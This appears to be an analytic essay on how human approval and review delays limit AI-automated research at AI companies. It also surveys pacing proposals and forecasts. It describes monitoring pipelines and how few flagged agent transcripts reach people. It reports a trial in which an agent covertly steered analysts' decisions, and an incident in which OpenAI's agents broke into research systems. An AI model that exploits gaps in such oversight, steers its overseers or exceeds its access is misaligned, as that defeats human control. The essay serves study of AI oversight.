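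Delay also gives people outside the company time to understand what is happening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the UN Security Council that AI could advance too quickly for people to keep up with it or step in. Before a government can order a shutdown, it has to learn of the danger and agree on a response. But slower research helps outsiders only if companies tell them about the research. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures of how much work they have handed to agents are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, which covered research speed at Anthropic, the public could not see most of the decisive evidence.

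### Paying for the wait without getting the check

How long agents wait for an approval has little to do with how carefully the approver reads the request. Suppose a manager sets aside forty minutes a day for approvals. She can spend ten minutes on each of four requests, but only thirty seconds on each of eighty, which is enough to read about 120 words. In both cases, the agents wait until she sits down to answer them.

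In the two-week example, the company soon loses its advantage if the approver is less careful. The table assumes the same 10% chance of a flaw in each turn.

| Approvals | Turns in two weeks | Average good turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 8.4 |
| Approver catches every flaw | 15 | 13.5 |
| Approver catches half | 15 | 9.7 |
| Approver catches one in ten | 15 | 7.6 |

Because approvals take time, they help the company get more good work done only if the approver catches at least about a quarter of the flaws.

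Companies have published little about how many flaws their approvers catch, but Anthropic has tested whether people who work with an agent still reach their own decisions.

### Whose decision was it?

In a randomised trial for the paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026). The analysts had to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme worked and whether to expand or end it.

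The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two reasonable answers. Turner (2026) describes some of these choices in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts could measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost, and could compare the farms with either of two statistical techniques. They also had to choose which farms to count and how to weight the data.

For each choice, the researchers randomly picked an answer for the agent to favour, without telling the analysts. The agent had to argue for that answer without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts chose the favoured answer 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. If analysts followed the agent on some decisions and agreed with it by chance on half of the rest, they followed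 it on 72% of decisions (0.72 + 0.28 / 2 = 0.86).

The agent strongly influenced all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives agreement rates of 92% for the measure of yield, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for which farms to count. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its arguments switched in 60% of cases when it favoured the other answer, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

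Few participants seemed aware that the agent had influenced them. Mediafax reports that 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word, while 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it influenced those who gave it more credit.

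The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all farms when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. By then, the analysts could compare a numerical result with a threshold for success, an improvement of 3–4%. Setting a threshold in advance may therefore protect a decision from an agent's influence as well as save time. The protection is only partial, because the result depended on earlier choices that the agent had influenced.

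The trial probably overstates what happens in ordinary work, since the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong. Both answers to each question were also reasonable, so an analyst lost little by agreeing with the agent. The results are good evidence that a person's approval may add little independent judgement, but weaker evidence that people would approve a bad proposal. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

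The analysts who used the agent did not obviously do worse work. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without an agent. The agent users' median time was 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the others. However, the 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain either difference.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a company would give its approvers deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject. American airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto the X-ray screens that staff watch, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know. People who suspect a test tend to be more alert, so even this method would probably overstate how well approvers normally catch flaws.

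### How much reaches a person

An approval comes before an action, but most safety checking at AI companies comes afterwards. AI monitors read transcripts of what agents did and flag the worrying ones for people. Checking afterwards adds almost no waiting time to the research loop, but it can only limit the harm from a bad step, because the agent has already taken it.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agents' activity inside the companies reaches human safety review. They infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts went to a person. For Anthropic, they calculate the share from the roughly 100,000 transcripts its monitors flag each week, which are one or two in every thousand, and the roughly 50 that people read. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one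 in a million.

Anthropic's estimate covers only its most-used internal platform. Both estimates also leave out the checking that researchers do when they read an agent's summary or review its code, so they don't mean that people ignore everything else. Reviewing only a tiny share of transcripts would be acceptable if most were harmless and the monitors sent people the ones that needed review.

It is uncertain how reliably human reviewers catch failures. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his co-authors work, has tested the automatic approval systems of Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after these systems. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step or of the AI summaries that feed it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers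 as future work.

The number of reviewers also limits what people can do in an emergency. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would presumably move more staff onto the job, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would always be enough. They recommend that governments treat a sudden increase in review times as a warning.

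### Three delays in one incident

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how long people take to contain a problem, counting from the agent's action. They divide this time into the delays before a monitor raises the alarm, before a person looks, and before that person fixes the problem.

OpenAI has published response times for one incident in 2026. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes later, and staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the total, which was up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, came after someone had started looking. The usual causes of decision latency, such as a sleeping manager or a full inbox, made almost no difference. The timings don't show whether the 2.5 hours went on understanding the alert, agreeing what to do or shutting the run down.

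Pistillo and colleagues infer from a separate OpenAI report that staff should either dismiss an alert as false or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Stopping this run took five times as long, though that standard may not have applied to it. An agent working at ten times human speed could do 28 hours of human work in the time the whole response took.

Anthropic's human safety reviews usually happen within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when a model is new. An agent running continuously at ten times human speed could do 42 forty-hour weeks of work in seven days. A company can learn about its agents from reviews on that schedule, but it can't use them to stop a fast agent partway through its work.

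A company could shorten the last delay by pausing every suspicious run before investigating it. That would interrupt a lot of harmless work, because monitors raise many false alarms. It could also let AI systems shut runs down without asking anyone, and Pistillo and colleagues expect long review times to push companies to do this. They want companies to separately report the alerts that AI systems resolve alone.

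### Why the last approvals cost the most

Under Amdahl's law, each step that a company automates makes the remaining human steps a larger part of the total, so keeping any one of them slows the loop by a larger percentage. Suppose the 8 hours of human waiting in the 21.2-hour cycle consist of four approvals of two hours each. Removing one makes the loop 10% faster. Removing the others one at a time makes it a further 12%, 13% and then 15% faster, although each removal saves the same two hours.

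Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition pressures companies to drop approvals because of the time they take. AI companies expect their models to help build the next ones, so a small lead could become permanent. A company that kept all four approvals while its rival dropped them would fall further behind each time through the loop.

The argument assumes that approvals only add delay. In the two-week example, a company that dropped a good approver would finish more turns but fewer good ones, so competition alone would give it a reason to keep her. The pressure to remove approvals is strongest when flaws are rare or approvers seldom catch them. It is also strong when mistakes harm people outside the company, because its managers then gain the speed without bearing the consequences. One example would be a dangerous model escaping its developers' control.

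### The decisions companies keep for people

Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the part of research that companies have handed over least to AI. They distinguish choosing which questions to investigate from authorising steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model.

People still do both, but they are giving up parts of the first. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where people still supervise and approve the work.

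Authorisation has changed less. OpenAI says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Anthropic's main rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers responsible for the scaling policy make the major decisions at these companies.

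Neither company has made clear which decisions it would leave to people however capable its agents became. In a filing for its planned sale of shares in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions", but didn't list them. Epoch AI's map of research tasks includes deciding whether to commit large amounts of computing and what to add to the main model, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list should include decisions about relaxing monitoring, starting large training runs, deploying new models inside the company, and shutdowns.

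Keeping people in charge of these decisions adds little delay, because large training runs are rare and last for weeks. Making the approval a real check is harder. An executive who reads a summary and a recommendation written by agents is in much the same position as the analysts in Anthropic's trial. She could disagree more easily if she wrote down what would change her mind before she saw the recommendation, or if a second team prepared the case against it.

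### Slowing down on purpose

An approval delays one step at a time, but in September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the whole industry's progress so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He did not ask companies to stop, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". Under his plan, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and authoritarian governments would eventually join. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

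The evaluators address secrecy directly, since they could follow the research without slowing it. But they may not be able to keep up with it at its present speed, because they read no faster than the company's own staff.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, earlier that month. Willison (2026) notes that it discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". OpenAI's post on research acceleration promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for something similar.

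In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would presumably suit whoever is ahead, which is a reason to want someone else to set the pace but doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

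Governments raised a different objection. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. If neither government will restrain its own companies, a company that slows down alone gives up its position and may not make the world any safer. Other critics told Amodei that pacing was far too weak and that companies should stop developing AI altogether.

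Musk, who supported Amodei, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Delaying releases would give society more time to prepare for each one, but the research loop would run as fast as before, and the models that outsiders can examine would fall further behind the ones doing the research.

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide some of the only data on what happens when a company slows part of its research. On July 20, after its agents had broken into some of its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter controls. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

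The August 7 restriction covered only Astra, and other models took up most of the computing it freed. Over the next week, Astra's use fell by 59.2% and the other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset 85% of the fall. This implies that the other models were already using about three times as much computing as Astra, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Controls on a service that every team used did reduce the total.

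The August figures are imperfect evidence. Teams working on other models were still recovering from the July shutdown, so some of the 17.2% rise might have happened anyway. Most of Astra's computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements, so part of the fall in its computing may reflect the end of those tests. The figures also measure computing, not research progress. Experiments on older models may do less to advance the most capable ones, in which case the restriction slowed the research that worried OpenAI even though the company's chips stayed in use.

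OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how companies use the computing power that new controls free up. A company could, for example, reserve it for safety research. Without such a rule, its researchers will probably use the time freed by a pause to run the next most useful experiment they are allowed to run.

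## If human delay vanished, what would set the pace of AI research?

Without human delays, AI agents would still have to wait for experiments. Experiments take twelve hours of the eighty-hour cycle, so even with no human delay and infinitely fast agents, the loop would run only 6.7 times as fast. This assumes agents would need the same experiments as people do now, and much of the disagreement about the future pace of AI research is about whether they would.

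An AI company might run out of chips for its experiments. Or it might have plenty of chips but be unable to run the experiments at the same time, because each one depends on the last. Some forecasters expect neither limit to matter much until research is many times faster than today.

### A ceiling set by computing power

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, and each trial uses chips. Tom Davidson, who had recently co-written a report arguing that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, examined this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

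Y = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of thinking people and AI put into research, and K is computing power. All three equal 1 today. The weight α determines how much thinking matters relative to computing, and Davidson sets it at 0.5.

The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how well extra thinking can make up for scarce chips. At ρ = 0, four times as much thinking always doubles the pace. Below zero, each further quadrupling helps less, and the pace has a ceiling. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ), so the estimate of 0.25 for code and human effort in software development corresponds to ρ = −3. For labour and capital in American manufacturing, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI used their figure to argue that a software explosion could end early.

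To find the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, keep computing at 1 and let thinking grow without limit. L^(−0.4) then shrinks to zero, which leaves:

ceiling = 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^(−2.5) = 5.7

On the same chips, research could never run more than about six times as fast as today, no matter how many agents the company had or how quickly they thought. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

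Removing human delay gives a company more thinking per day. The table shows how much the formula says that would help.

| Thinking multiplied by | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value within this range matters little until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the difference, because when thinking has grown only 1,000-fold, research is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

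### Why the ceiling may be higher

Davidson's case for a ρ near zero starts with the weakness of the economic estimates. They mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a software explosion would multiply it by thousands. They also tend to cover short periods, and a factory that suddenly doubles its workforce gets little from the new workers until it reorganises, which can take years. A company full of fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

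The estimates count additional workers but not better or faster ones, which matter more in research than in manufacturing. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much AI progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that it would be six times as fast.

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that a company can run more of them on the same chips. If a better algorithm halves the computing a model needs, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of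 chips, which made such experiments rarer.

The answer depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and the evidence is mixed. Karpathy's 20 improvements to a small model also sped up a larger one, but Anthropic's researchers gained almost nothing when they applied an idea from their small-scale experiments to Claude Sonnet 4.

Davidson's remaining argument is that a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't use many chips. It could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve the software around a model rather than the model itself. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, which he defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He describes the post as "thrown together quickly", and his belief that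 a ceiling below ten is implausible rests largely on conversations with AI researchers.

### Experiments that have to happen in order

The CES formula does not account for the order in which work happens. It treats a thousand chips running for a day as equal to one chip running for a thousand days, but ten one-day experiments that must run in sequence take ten days on any number of chips. Trammell adds this limit to the economics of AI research. He starts by observing that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, while two research teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would.

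He uses the term "parallelisation technology" for whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of agents. In his model, the research effort a company can use is either the researchers and chips it has or the number its parallelisation technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. A company that could run a million agents but coordinate only 10,000 would gain nothing from the other 990,000.

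Once AI has automated research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. The outcome then depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

| Parallelisation technology improves | Result after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion, as in conventional models |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research inputs | A slower explosion |
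| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but without continuing acceleration |

Experiments limit parallel work because parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each run. Coordination also limits parallel work, since agents can repeat each other's work or fail to learn from each other's results. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when machines replace people, because new copies of an agent start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without training. After that, there would still be a limit to how many agents could usefully work together.

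Identical copies of an AI tend to share the same blind spots. At Anthropic, for example, agents without assigned starting directions soon settled on similar ideas. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have, but thinks that developers could eventually make agents more varied than human teams.

Nobody knows which of his three cases is right, because economists have barely studied how parallelisable research is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, for example to make a small language model train more efficiently. This would show how large a group can get before its agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

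### Fifty years of thinking in one

Few people have good intuitions about research at many times human speed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* therefore starts with a slower-than-normal company and uses it to estimate what a faster one would gain. Its three imaginary companies (slow, normal and fast) have the same total computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a standard Nvidia chip.

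| | Slowed company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at today's median | Similar to today's companies | All equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

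The automated company represents one whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, so the table lists the company's time as 50 years and divides its number of chips by 50.

The essay guesses that the slowed company would achieve in its week at most about what the normal company achieves in a tenth of a year. If computing alone set the pace, it would learn as much in that week as the normal company does in a full year. The essay argues that if less time, fewer people and less skill make research ten times less productive, then more of all three should make it at least ten times more productive. Its best estimate is that the automated company would be about 20 times more productive.

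Most of the additional thinking comes from serial speed. The essay assumes heavy losses when more researchers work in parallel, so 50 times as many researchers are worth only about 3.2 times as much (50^0.3), while a 50-fold increase in speed counts in full. Together they give the automated company the equivalent of 160 times as much thinking, before counting gains in ability.

A researcher who does a year of thinking in a week would lose much of that advantage if each decision had to wait until Monday for a person. The comparison is therefore an estimate for full automation, with no person on the critical path.

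### Does slowing down tell us about speeding up?

The essay's conclusion depends on the loss from slowing down being similar to the gain from speeding up. In the CES formula, this is true only when ρ is close to zero. The table shows the effect of dividing or multiplying thinking by 160 while computing stays the same, ignoring differences in ability.

| ρ | 160 times less thinking | 160 times more thinking |
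|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 times slower | 12.6 times faster |
| −0.2 | 23.5 times slower | 6.8 times faster |
| −0.4 | 38.5 times slower | 4.2 times faster |

Someone could therefore agree that the slowed company would be crippled and still expect automation to bring only a modest gain. The essay compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times the usual amount hardly improves it.

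The formula gives this result because it assumes that thinking and computing are in balance today. The essay argues that such a balance would be a strange coincidence, since the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, while the number of researchers has grown much less. A commenter on Davidson's post made the same point by imagining a world where one slow researcher, Bob, does all AI research with today's chips. Bob could apply the formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent machines would speed up his work only about fourfold. He would be wrong, because today's companies already move far more than four times as fast as he would.

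This is a strong objection to fixing a ceiling at today's level of computing, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. Another commenter points out that the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs has not grown with the supply of chips. If those experiments are the scarce input, ten-million-fold growth in computing is weak evidence about what happens when they run short. The commenter asks whether anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model. The essay's reply is that a company could aim for smaller final models, so that more experiments were close to full size. This would mean giving up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research ran many times faster.

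The slowed company may also be a poor comparison because people need time to settle into a project, so they do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. Giving the company two weeks would partly correct for this. The essay also leaves out the minimum time that experiments take however fast researchers think, which is the limit Trammell describes. The estimate of 20 times therefore applies best to research whose experiments a company can run in parallel.

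### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No company is fully automated, so none of these arguments has been tested directly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has tested whether research has already sped up while people still direct it. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

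*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's description of the evidence it could examine, which included scores for unreleased models, past algorithmic gains, training compute, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The public version of METR's report centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

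This is better evidence about the research loop than agent-workdays or lines of code, because every delay between an idea and a better model affects it. It also shows that research has accelerated despite human delay, but not how much faster Anthropic would be without that delay.

The estimate depends on which models are counted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 without the newest models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 estimate might mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'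 models.

Chan and Huamani also caution, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Agents most often need a person on these messy tasks.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speedup, with considerable uncertainty, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people with their research, but METR sees some signs that work AI does entirely alone will soon matter more.

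The staff's estimates were much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

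If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7. By Davidson's formula, that takes about three times as much thinking on a fixed supply of chips, whether ρ is 0, −0.2 or −0.4. If Anthropic's researchers really were doing 12 times as much, the formula would give a pace of 2.6 to 3.5 times. Either the polls overstate the gain or something else is slowing the research loop, possibly slow human decisions.

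In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) reached a similar figure from different evidence. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and AI may write more lines of code for the same result.

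METR also looked for limits that might stop further gains over the next twelve months and found no significant ones in algorithms, computing for training or experiments, or data. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the limits changed several times during the assessment. Its list doesn't include the time people take to direct the work, so the finding is weak evidence that human decisions will not become the main limit.

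### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still share its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made cuts, and say which findings depended on the removed evidence. Even the people who saw all the evidence were uncertain, because much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations.

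Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged.

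An earlier document shows how much an outside reader can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public document understated the acceleration overall.

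In a review published in May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, finding that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk and that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The November assessment suggests that such acceleration has begun.

### Forecasts after the assessment

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed their predictions within a week. *AI 2027* had described AI moving from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

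The group's milestones show when it expects people to stop being necessary. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Human delay could still limit that company if it depended on people to choose and judge experiments. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It would then no longer be worth waiting for a person's answer, except when the company chooses to require human approval.

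In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under their model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%.

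They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

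The three later estimates don't account for automation speeding up progress further. The full model does, which is one reason its date is earlier. But its date moves later when the model is matched to a smaller speedup in May as well as the one in November, so the date is sensitive to how quickly the acceleration began. All four dates rely partly on evidence from one company. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

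Other readers of METR's assessment changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and argues that anyone who had believed what the companies said about themselves should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts depend too heavily on benchmarks. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies, where agents handle much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's earlier measurements predict. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about that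 company.

Both could be right if benchmark scores are improving twice as fast but agents still often need help with long, poorly defined tasks. Companies would then keep people involved for longer than forecast in November. During that time, chip supply and experiments that must run in sequence would still limit the pace of research, and human delay would slow it further.
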